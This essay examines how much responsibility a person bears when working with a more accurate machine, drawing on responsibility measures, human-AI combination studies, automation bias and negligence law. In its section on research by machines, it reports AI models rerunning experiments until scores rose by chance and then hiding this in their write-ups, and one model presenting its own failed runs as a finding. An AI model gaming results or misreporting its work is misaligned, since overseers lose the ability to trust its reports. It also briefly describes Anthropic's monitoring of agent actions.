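A human who ignores all the evidence and tosses a coin has a share of 1, because knowing the machine's recommendation doesn't help predict how the coin will land. If the human and the machine are both perfect judges, they always agree, so the human's share is 0, even if the human did all the work of judging without consulting the machine. The measure therefore tracks how unpredictable the human is to someone who knows the machine's verdict, rather than reliance or merit.

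The same problem arises when the judges are good but not perfect. Suppose a human and a machine judge the same cases without influencing each other, half of the cases call for action, and each judge is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree in 82% of cases, and the human's share is 0.68. If both improve to 99%, still without influencing each other, they agree in 98% of cases and the share falls to 0.14. A hospital that found such a fall could not conclude that its pharmacists had stopped thinking for themselves. It could find out by asking them to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation.

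A human who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends also has a share of 0, because the recommendation perfectly predicts the decision. Yet every outcome would be different without this person. Such people are presumably rare, but the example shows that a share of 0 does not always mean the human makes no difference.

The measure also leaves out what is at stake in each case. If Ines overrules the system once in 1,000 doses and the other conditions of the first example hold, her share is about 0.01, whether each intervention saves a life or only changes the colour of a label. Douer and Meyer include the consequences of mistakes when they work out how a rational person would decide, but not when they convert those decisions into a share.

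*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes Douer and Meyer's model as measuring how much of the outcome depends on variability that the human introduces. The paper offers a different measure, for people and machines moving in a shared space, that treats both alike. Douer and Meyer's measure treats them differently because it excludes from the human share whatever the machine's verdict predicts, even if the human would have decided the same way alone. Subtracting the human share from the total therefore doesn't give what the machine contributed by itself.

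### A dairy operator with a share of zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel that stores milk in 30 large containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and indicates that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Flushing that container ruins the milk and costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can first go to the container, climb a ladder and look inside. This takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty.

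Each container runs out of milk about 4.8 times a day, so 99.975% of alerts are correct. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty 90% of the time. If an operator thinks the container is full when an alert arrives, the chance that it is full rises only from 0.025% to about 0.22%. Flushing the container then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for going to look. Looking would be worthwhile only if the chance exceeded about 13%. The cheapest policy is therefore to flush after every alert, whatever the operator remembers. The alert then determines the decision, and the operator's share of the responsibility is zero.

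(The dairy and laboratory papers both misprint the top of the fraction as H(X,Y) − H(X), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the decision and the recommendation taken together. It should be H(X,Y) − H(Y). The dairy result is unaffected, because H(X) and H(Y) are equal when the operator always complies.)

The researchers then described incidents to five people at the dairy. In one, the shift supervisor had filled a container half an hour earlier and left the control room. The operator obeyed a false alert, and the dairy lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker all held him fully responsible. In another incident, the container had last received milk some hours earlier and the loss was 2,000 shekels. The production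 worker still held the operator fully responsible, but the other three now thought him only partly responsible. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how observers generally judge operators.

The colleagues may have been right about the first incident. A full container lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is probably false. The calculation used the average reliability of the operators' memories and included only two options, flushing or climbing the ladder. As the shift supervisor pointed out, the operator could have called him back, which would have cost much less than 750 shekels. The share of zero correctly describes a policy of flushing after every alert, but it does not show that the policy was right that morning.

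### One event instead of the average

The colleagues were also judging one ruined container of milk, whereas the model averages over all the alerts. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure for single events. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the person's act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so those voters each have a degree of 1. The losing candidate's voters have a degree of 0.

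On this pivotality measure, the dairy operator's degree of responsibility is 1, because the milk would have survived if he had not pressed the button. Ines's degree is also 1 if refusing the dose would have stopped it. If the system would have released the dose anyway, one other thing would have to change before her decision mattered, so her degree would be 1/2. These numbers don't depend on how accurate the machine is. As long as Ines can stop a dose, her degree of responsibility for an overdose she approved stays at 1, even though her average share can fall almost to zero. The two numbers are compatible because the degree measures what her approval did in this case, while the average share measures what her decisions add across all cases.

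Douer and Meyer object that the pivotality measure is deterministic and needs a known set of actions and a known outcome, but a designer has to compare systems before anything has happened. This is a good reason to use a different measure for design, but it does not count against using pivotality after an accident. The more recent *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also applies the underlying approach, considering what would have happened otherwise, to situations that involve chance. It covers groups of agents, including agents that consider their own potential responsibility when choosing a strategy.

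Chockler and Halpern distinguish a person's degree of responsibility from their degree of blame, which is the responsibility they could expect to have, given what they knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If Ines reasonably believes that one dose in 1,000 is harmful and has no other information, her degree of blame for approving a harmful dose is 0.001. With a system that errs once in 100,000 doses, it is 0.00001. The degree of blame therefore falls as the machine improves, but it is not moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and the alternatives they had.

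Douer and Meyer later developed their own measures for single events (*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, 2023). One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. It compares what someone should believe given all the evidence with what they should believe given only the machine's evidence, or only the human's. The other estimates how reasonable the human's action was, given everything they knew at the time.

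In their worked example, a machine is somewhat more sensitive than its operator. It classifies an object as a signal, which is what the operator is supposed to detect. The probability that the machine is right is 72% based on its classification alone, but only 1% based on the operator's unusually strong contrary evidence alone. Combining the two gives 8%. The operator's evidence accounts for 79% of the information, and overruling the machine is fully reasonable. But the object turns out to be a signal, and the operator suffers a loss. The operator, though less able than the machine, has most of the causal responsibility for a bad decision without having made a mistake.

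The reasonableness score changes with the units used for payoffs, because it depends on the exponential of the difference in expected value between the chosen action and the best one. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the slightly worse of two actions is 78% reasonable. If the payoffs were in dollars, restating them in dimes would reduce the score to about 9%, although the decision would be the same. A court or hospital could use the measure to identify the better action, but should not read much into a score between 0 and 1.

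*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) instead compares the joint system with a human who works alone. In its model, the AI decides when it is confident and passes other cases to a person. Using this arrangement is blameworthy to the extent that it raises the probability of a wrong decision, with a discount for any savings, so there is no blame if it makes no more mistakes than the human would. Responsibility for an individual mistake depends on who decided the case. If the AI did, responsibility goes to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for passing cases on. This applies even if the human would have made the same mistake, because a responsible system should always consider passing the case to a person. If the AI passed the case on and the human got it wrong, the human is responsible. An accurate machine can thus make the arrangement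 blameless while the human remains responsible for mistakes in the cases passed to them.

### When the human or the machine changes

Douer and Meyer's original model assumes that the human and the machine behave the same way throughout, and that the pattern can be found from records kept over a long enough period. A dosing system that stays fixed after training may come close to meeting these assumptions if the patients and pharmacists don't change much. For a machine that keeps adapting, like the care-home robot, a share calculated from last month's records may be wrong. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it settles. That works for a machine that learns for a while and then stops, but in the robot's case the share may never settle.

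People change too. Ines needs time to learn how reliable the system is, and she may be less accurate at the end of a night shift than at the beginning. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) adapts the model to decisions in which such conditions change. It finds that a machine needs high sensitivity to influence people much, but that even a very sensitive machine is unlikely to change the mind of a person who is also very sensitive. This can lead to what Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff", in which fatigue makes an operator less accurate, so the machine's influence grows and the operator's causal responsibility drops, although the machine has not improved.

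## Does the human still add anything once the machine is better at the task?

A person working with a better machine can still improve the result in three ways. The person may have information the machine lacks. For example, Ines might hear from a nurse, before it is in the record, that a patient has stopped eating, which can make some blood thinners act more strongly. The person may also judge some cases better than the machine does, even if they judge most cases worse. And people choose what the machine should aim for, such as how many extra clots are worth risking to prevent one bleed. The human share reaches zero, the limit in Douer and Meyer's model, only when the person can add nothing in any of these ways.

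Greater capability doesn't remove all three equally. Missing information is mostly a problem of access. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives examples in explaining why AI has not taken over people's email: the AI lacks information about someone's schedule, whether they want a job, or what they said in an earlier conversation. A more capable model would still lack this information, but the existing model might have it if given access to the person's calendar and old messages.

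### Chess

Chess comes close to testing judgement alone, because both players can see the whole board and the rules fix the goal. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a form of the game in which each player consults a computer. In 2005, an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill in directing their programs. Programs at the time still misjudged some kinds of position, so a person who knew their weaknesses could help.

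Chess programs are now far stronger than any human. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and are allowed to use programs, and games between the leading players almost always end in draws. Human choices therefore seem to change few results, although with so many draws, a player who did add something would struggle to show it. Players also still have some choice of goals. For example, a player who needs a win in the last round may prefer a risky move that the program rates slightly lower.

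### Why it is hard to help a better machine

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations beat people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two improved on the better partner's results when that partner was the human, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also fell short of the better partner in tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

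A person can still know the right answer in some cases where a better machine doesn't, but those cases become much harder to pick out as the machine improves. Suppose there are two possible answers, the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 34 of every 100 cases, and the machine is right in 27 of those and the person in 7. If they settle disagreements by coin flip, the pair is right only 80% of the time. To improve on the machine alone, the person must be almost four times as likely to overrule it in a disagreement where it is wrong as in one where it is right. If the machine improves to 99% and the person stays the same, that ratio rises to about 42.

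The 2024 analysis covered mostly older AI that classified things or made predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). This range overlaps with the earlier one, so the result isn't good evidence that the loss has grown.

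AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably contains few tests of the newest models. Its benchmark, the score of the better partner, is also slightly too high, because luck helps to determine which partner looks better in a small experiment.

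Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. It fits the calculation above, because someone who does a separate part of the task doesn't have to judge when to overrule the machine.

### Pooling diagnoses

Medical teams can also avoid the problem of overruling by collecting separate opinions and combining them with a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone. Adding a single AI model to a group of people helped, as did adding people to a group of AI models. The mixed groups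 did better because people and AI made systematically different errors, which partly cancelled out.

This is the best evidence here that human judgement can add to a good machine's, but the benefit depends on how far ahead the machine is. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely conditions. A machine is right 90% of the time, two doctors are each right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right about 93% of the time. If the machine improves to 99%, the same vote is right only about 96% of the time, because the two doctors can outvote it. A better rule would consult four doctors and overturn the machine's answer only if all four disagreed with it. That would raise accuracy from 99% to about 99.25%.

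Written cases also give the doctors and the machines the same facts, so the study doesn't measure what a doctor might learn by examining the patient.

### Storms and world events

AI is now ahead in one important part of hurricane forecasting, predicting a storm's track. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that Google DeepMind's model had predicted tracks better than any other publicly available model so far that year, and had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30% at five days.

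*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Center's forecasters began using the model in their official forecasts in 2025. The official forecast therefore combined the work of people and machines, and it did worse than one of those machines alone, as combinations did in some of the experiments. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models initially predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there. One storm is weak evidence, but the model's average error over the season was also lower.

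Besides accuracy, the forecasters aim to avoid abrupt changes from one forecast to the next, because officials plan evacuations around the forecasts. This may make the forecasts somewhat less accurate. Someone must also decide how many unnecessary evacuations are worth accepting to avoid missing a necessary one, and although a smaller track error makes that decision easier, a person still has to make it.

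People have kept up with machines better in forecasting contests about politics, business and other events. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also puts AI roughly level with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

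The professionals may still add something when they are tied with the bots, because two equally good forecasters can help each other a great deal if they tend to be wrong about different questions. If the bots pull well ahead, the professionals will face the same problem as the doctors in the calculation above.

### Research by machines

AI research is a useful case because it mixes tasks that machines already do well with others that they do badly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much of the company's own research its model Claude performs. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of it from a general instruction while people only supervised. It led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the figures, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).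 Over 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and Claude did none of it entirely without people.

Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its work records. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Claude is not an ideal judge of how much Claude does, so the exact figure deserves caution, but a constant bias in the ratings would not easily explain such a large rise. People supplied the instruction even in the work that Claude led.

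In tests of complete projects, people had more to do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new training technique. They gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, then hid or played this down in their write-ups, so the researchers had to check everything.

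Newer models do better, but they still fall short on some ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so they cannot easily replace the person who reviews it.

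In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A competent supervisor would have caught this without having to be faster or better at running the experiment.

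No model met the standard, but the finding is less striking because the tasks leave out some of the work that Epoch's staff do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the researchers keep removing tasks that machines have mastered, people will always look necessary for the tasks that remain.

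### How closely people check

People can only add their judgement if they look at what the machine is doing, and at Anthropic they look at very little of it directly. The company's automatic monitor checks agents' actions before they happen. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 agents made over a billion decisions and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. People chose what the monitors should look for, but reviewers never see most individual actions. The engineers who assigned the work may look at the results.

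Scientists who use a chatbot tend to be more involved. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, which is a sensible use of limited attention. They had signed up for a special plan, so other scientists may behave differently. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

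These figures do not show how often people approve something without reading it. A scientist who asks no further questions may have checked the answer carefully and found nothing wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code, who often let it run without approving each step, may review the finished program instead. Someone who approves every step may not be reading any of them. To find out whether Ines was checking, a hospital could record whether she opened the kidney results before approving a dose, or occasionally insert a wrong recommendation to see whether she stopped it.

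### Checkable answers and open questions

Human judgement is likely to disappear first from tasks whose answers are easy to check. A developer can train a model on many past storms because their paths are known. If a program can test each attempt, as with much computer code, the machine can also make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes, so nobody has to recognise the good answer. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

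However, a check covers only what someone thought to test, so a program can pass every test and still not do what its users need.

The only test of open-ended work, such as deciding which research idea is worth pursuing, is often the opinion of competent people. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a fairly small model trained on the ratings beat the leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Human judgement of open-ended work may therefore also lose its advantage once machines have enough examples of that judgement to learn from. The scientists were imperfect judges too, since they favoured ideas that resembled their own.

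Choosing goals is different because a machine is "better" only by some standard, and someone has to choose the standard. A dosing system may predict clots and bleeds far more accurately than Ines, but how many clots to risk to prevent a bleed still depends on what patients care about.

People already get some help from AI in choosing goals. Liao and colleagues found that scientists usually supplied the specific research question and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it, but often asked the AI to propose directions when they were exploring. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) studied research agents that 35 laboratories ran for twelve weeks. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier describes the agents as reliable checkers when they ran the code, but says they had few new ideas. Because people set the topics, the study doesn't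 show how well the agents would have chosen them.

A future system might predict a patient's wishes better than Ines or the patient's doctor could, but what the patient wanted would still determine whether the prediction was right. People can therefore keep a role in choosing goals however much the machine improves, as long as they keep a say. That role need not belong to the operator. If the developer fixed the balance between clots and bleeds years ago and Ines cannot change it, she adds nothing to the choice of goals, although other people did.

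### Adding nothing and being to blame

Performance data measure what people added to a machine's work, but blame often depends on what they could have added. Two pharmacists might work with identical dosing systems without making the doses more accurate. One sees only the record that the system has already used and has no way to spot the system's errors. The other often hears useful information from the nurses but doesn't bother to act on it. An experiment that compared each pharmacist and system with the system alone would give both pharmacists the same score, but only the second could be to blame for an overdose that the nurses' information would have prevented.

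A pharmacist who overrules a dosing system too often may make its doses worse on average and still have had an excellent reason to overrule it in the case that went wrong. Her average record doesn't settle whether she should have deferred to the system in that case, because that depends on what she knew at the time.

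## Is a person to blame for following a better machine, or for overruling it?

An operator can go wrong by either following or overruling a machine that is usually right. If Ines approves whatever the dosing system recommends, she shares in its errors, but if she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she will usually be the one who is wrong.

Suppose each dose is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The machine is right 98% of the time and Ines 90%, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases they disagree about 116 times, and the machine is right in 98 of those, or about 84%, and Ines in 18. Overruling the machine is better only if wrongly following it would do more than about 5.4 times (98 divided by 18) as much harm as wrongly overruling it. If the machine improves to 99.9%, they still disagree in about 101 cases, but Ines is right in only about one of them, and the factor rises to 111.

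In a pharmacy, a factor of 5.4 is easy to reach. Wrongly stopping a dose may delay treatment by an hour, while wrongly releasing one may cause a bleed in the brain. Ines can also phone the ward before she decides. When she disagrees with the 99.9% machine, the chance that the machine is wrong is about 0.9%, so a call that settles the matter is worth making if the trouble it takes is less than 0.9% of the harm it might prevent. Ten minutes on the phone is far less than that when the harm is a brain bleed. Ines can therefore have good reason to check even when she should not trust her own opinion over the machine's.

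### When the averages mislead

Because dangerous doses are rare, a less accurate person can have good reason to dismiss a better machine's warning. Suppose one dose in 100 is dangerous, and the 98% accurate machine and Ines are each as accurate on dangerous doses as on safe ones. When the machine flags a dose that Ines thinks is safe, she is right about 95% of the time, because most of the machine's flags are false alarms. But she is right only about once in 540 times when she thinks a dose is dangerous and the machine passes it.

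The machine may also be much worse with some patients than it is on average. If the dosing system is right only 60% of the time when a patient's kidneys are failing, and Ines is still right 90% of the time, she is right in about 86% of their disagreements over such patients (again assuming the two answers are equally likely). She can use this only if somebody has found the weakness and told her.

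When a person and a machine share some errors, their agreement is less reassuring, but the person has more reason to defer when they disagree. Suppose Ines and the 98% machine are both wrong in one case in 100, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty laboratory results, rather than the one in 500 expected if their errors were independent. The machine is then right in 90% of their disagreements. But when they agree, they are wrong about 1.1% of the time instead of 0.23%.

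### Does good reason to defer excuse the person who defers?

A patient who takes the medicine her doctor prescribed is not to blame if the doctor made a mistake that she had no reason to suspect. On one view, a clinician who relies on a well-tested machine has the same excuse. *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) discusses a dermatologist who disagrees with an algorithm about a possible skin cancer when both are similarly confident. According to *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026), Grote and Berens thought that deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, since it had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they also thought that deferring makes it less clear who is accountable, according to *Trade-offs in algorithmic clinical decision making* (2020),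 an Econsalut blog post on Grote and Berens's article.

Overruling a good machine can also be the morally worse choice. Pozzi and colleagues mention the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured.

The comparison with a patient leaves out that the hospital employs Ines to check the prescription, which nobody expects a patient to do. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, consider the argument that a machine's proven accuracy makes a physician who follows it somewhat less responsible for a wrong diagnosis. They reply that the physician must still make a diagnosis, because otherwise nobody could be responsible for a mistake. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence.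 The machine offers no reasons in this sense and does not respond to any, so the physician must either accept a recommendation she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to say why it is wrong.

One of Kempt and Nagel's examples is less persuasive than they suppose. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But it would be strange to ignore the diagnosis, and if the colleague was right far more often than the doctor, adopting it might be best for the patient. The doctor would then be answerable for adopting it, and could give the colleague's record as a reason.

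Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the machine confirms the physician's diagnosis, the physician may proceed, and if it contradicts the diagnosis, another physician must give an opinion. How well this works depends on the machine's accuracy. Suppose both doctors are right 90% of the time and all errors are independent. If both disagree with a machine that is right 98% of the time, the doctors are right about 62% of the time, so the second opinion is useful. If the machine is right 99.9% of the time, they are right only about 7.5% of the time. Letting two doctors outvote such a machine would keep responsibility clearly with people, but more patients would get the wrong diagnosis. To justify overruling it, the second doctor would have to contribute new information or a specific reason to distrust it.

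The rule also treats agreement as safe. Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that a physician who agrees with the machine has as much to justify as one who disagrees. Shared errors support their argument, because the more errors physician and machine have in common, the weaker their agreement is as evidence. It is weaker still if the physician sees the machine's answer first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a physician could then shape a diagnosis to fit the machine's, and suggest a system that responds only after the physician has made a diagnosis.

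Accuracy cannot settle some disagreements between a person and a machine. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner. The doctor, who has heard how much the patient fears another bleed, prefers to monitor the clot without treating it. Medical evidence does not settle which is better, and part of the question is how much risk of bleeding the patient will accept. The doctor might reasonably choose a short course of treatment, which neither she nor the system had suggested at first. The system's record of predicting clots would not excuse her for ignoring what the patient wanted.

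On a question of fact, Ines seems to have a good enough reason to defer to the system if it is right more often than she is and nothing about the patient suggests it is wrong this time. Pilots flying in cloud trust their instruments over their own sense of balance for a similar reason. But Ines can honestly say that nothing suggested an error only if she looked for signs of one.

### Deferring without looking

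Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reviews experiments on it. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% complied, although their other instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made this mistake. In another experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, they made the recommended mistake 65.8% more often when given incorrect advice than when given none, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed it.

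Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people don't consult evidence within reach, and strong automation bias when people see contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence. They object to the strong form because the operator gives up her own judgement, which was the reason for having a human there, and because the machine's general reliability is not enough to justify such a high-stakes decision.

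The strong form is hard to tell apart from sensible deference. In one study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, 28 pathologists made 560 estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in a sample with help from AI. In 67 cases they gave up their own estimate for the AI's. This improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, but a pathologist who changed her mind could not know whether the change would help. Their example of a loan officer is clearer. He thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, and he knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such people. He follows its high-risk rating anyway because it has usually been right. He is at fault because he had a specific reason to think that its record did not apply to this applicant.

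A habit of not checking is blameworthy if a sensible policy would have included the check that the person skipped. This depends on how burdensome the check is, how bad the error would be, and whether there was any warning. The dairy operator who flushed a container after every alert was following a sensible policy, even though he rarely looked inside. Ines has no such defence if she ignored a result on her own screen. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload, an exclusion that would cover the ten-second check. Blame also depends on how many competent people would have made the same mistake. If three-quarters of trained pilots shut down the wrong engine, most of the criticism belongs to whoever designed and tested the checklist.

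The design of a system can also make its operators feel less responsible. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls this effect a "moral buffer". One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but she worries that overworked staff could come to treat its output as the decision and feel that the computer, not they, had turned off the life support. She also criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Her evidence is mostly indirect. For example, she cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which tested the effect of distance from a victim rather than the effect of computer advice. In those experiments, 70% of people refused to give electric shocks to someone they could see, but only 35%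 refused when the person was out of sight.

If Ines feels less responsible, she may be less careful, but she is just as responsible. Cummings reports an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people in a simulated cockpit made fewer such errors when they had to justify their performance. Jovchevski and colleagues add that this worked only when people were accountable for overall performance or accuracy. The result suggests that people can at least partly control the habit, which makes it fairer to blame them for it. Hospitals can also use this kind of accountability to reduce it.

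Some people follow a machine to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues describe American physicians who risk getting a reputation for overprescribing, and even losing their licences, if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions. A physician who knows that a patient needs more pain relief but withholds it to protect herself is partly to blame, but so are the people who made it dangerous for her to do the right thing.

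### Medical negligence

Negligence depends on whether a professional acted reasonably, not on whether she was right. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies English law to doctors who use diagnostic AI. Under the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper. The *Bolitho* case of 1997 adds that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a practice can be negligent even if the whole profession follows it. English courts have not yet worked out how these tests apply to AI, and much of what follows is Berz's proposal.

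Berz argues that a doctor who overrules an AI system is not negligent merely because the system is more accurate than doctors on average. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this one. A patient who sues would have to show that the system's superiority made the difference for this doctor and this patient, which is rarely possible. The doctor has a duty to follow the system only if a regulator has approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and she can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, she may depart from it if she has a clinical reason, which she should record.

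Suppose an endorsed tool fails to flag a brain tumour, the doctor investigates no further, and the delay causes irreversible harm. Berz thinks her reliance on the tool is reasonable on the face of it, but not if the tool was never meant for such a patient, if other test results pointed to a tumour, or if the stakes were grave and she could discern no reason for the tool's answer. The law would thus judge following and overruling a tool in the same way, by what the doctor knew and what she did about it.

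Berz's requirement that the doctor understand the recommendation may be too strict. If a system gave no usable explanations but was right 99.9% of the time, it would be hard to defend a doctor who overruled it without a particular reason to doubt it.

### What mock jurors think

In the United States, lay jurors often decide whether a doctor was negligent. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. An AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that physicians who accepted advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected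 it. But physicians who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care had no such protection. Standard care seems to have protected physicians less when the AI had recommended something else.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked a similar question about radiologists in 2025. They gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The figures below show the share of participants who held the radiologist liable, as reported by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

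| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Bernstein told Brown University that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. This was sensible, because dismissing a flag is more reasonable if half of all flags are false.

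The team's follow-up study in 2026 varied how the radiologist worked. In each version, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was none. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when he or she looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked twice. The error was the same, so participants were apparently judging how much care the radiologist had taken. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second look would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

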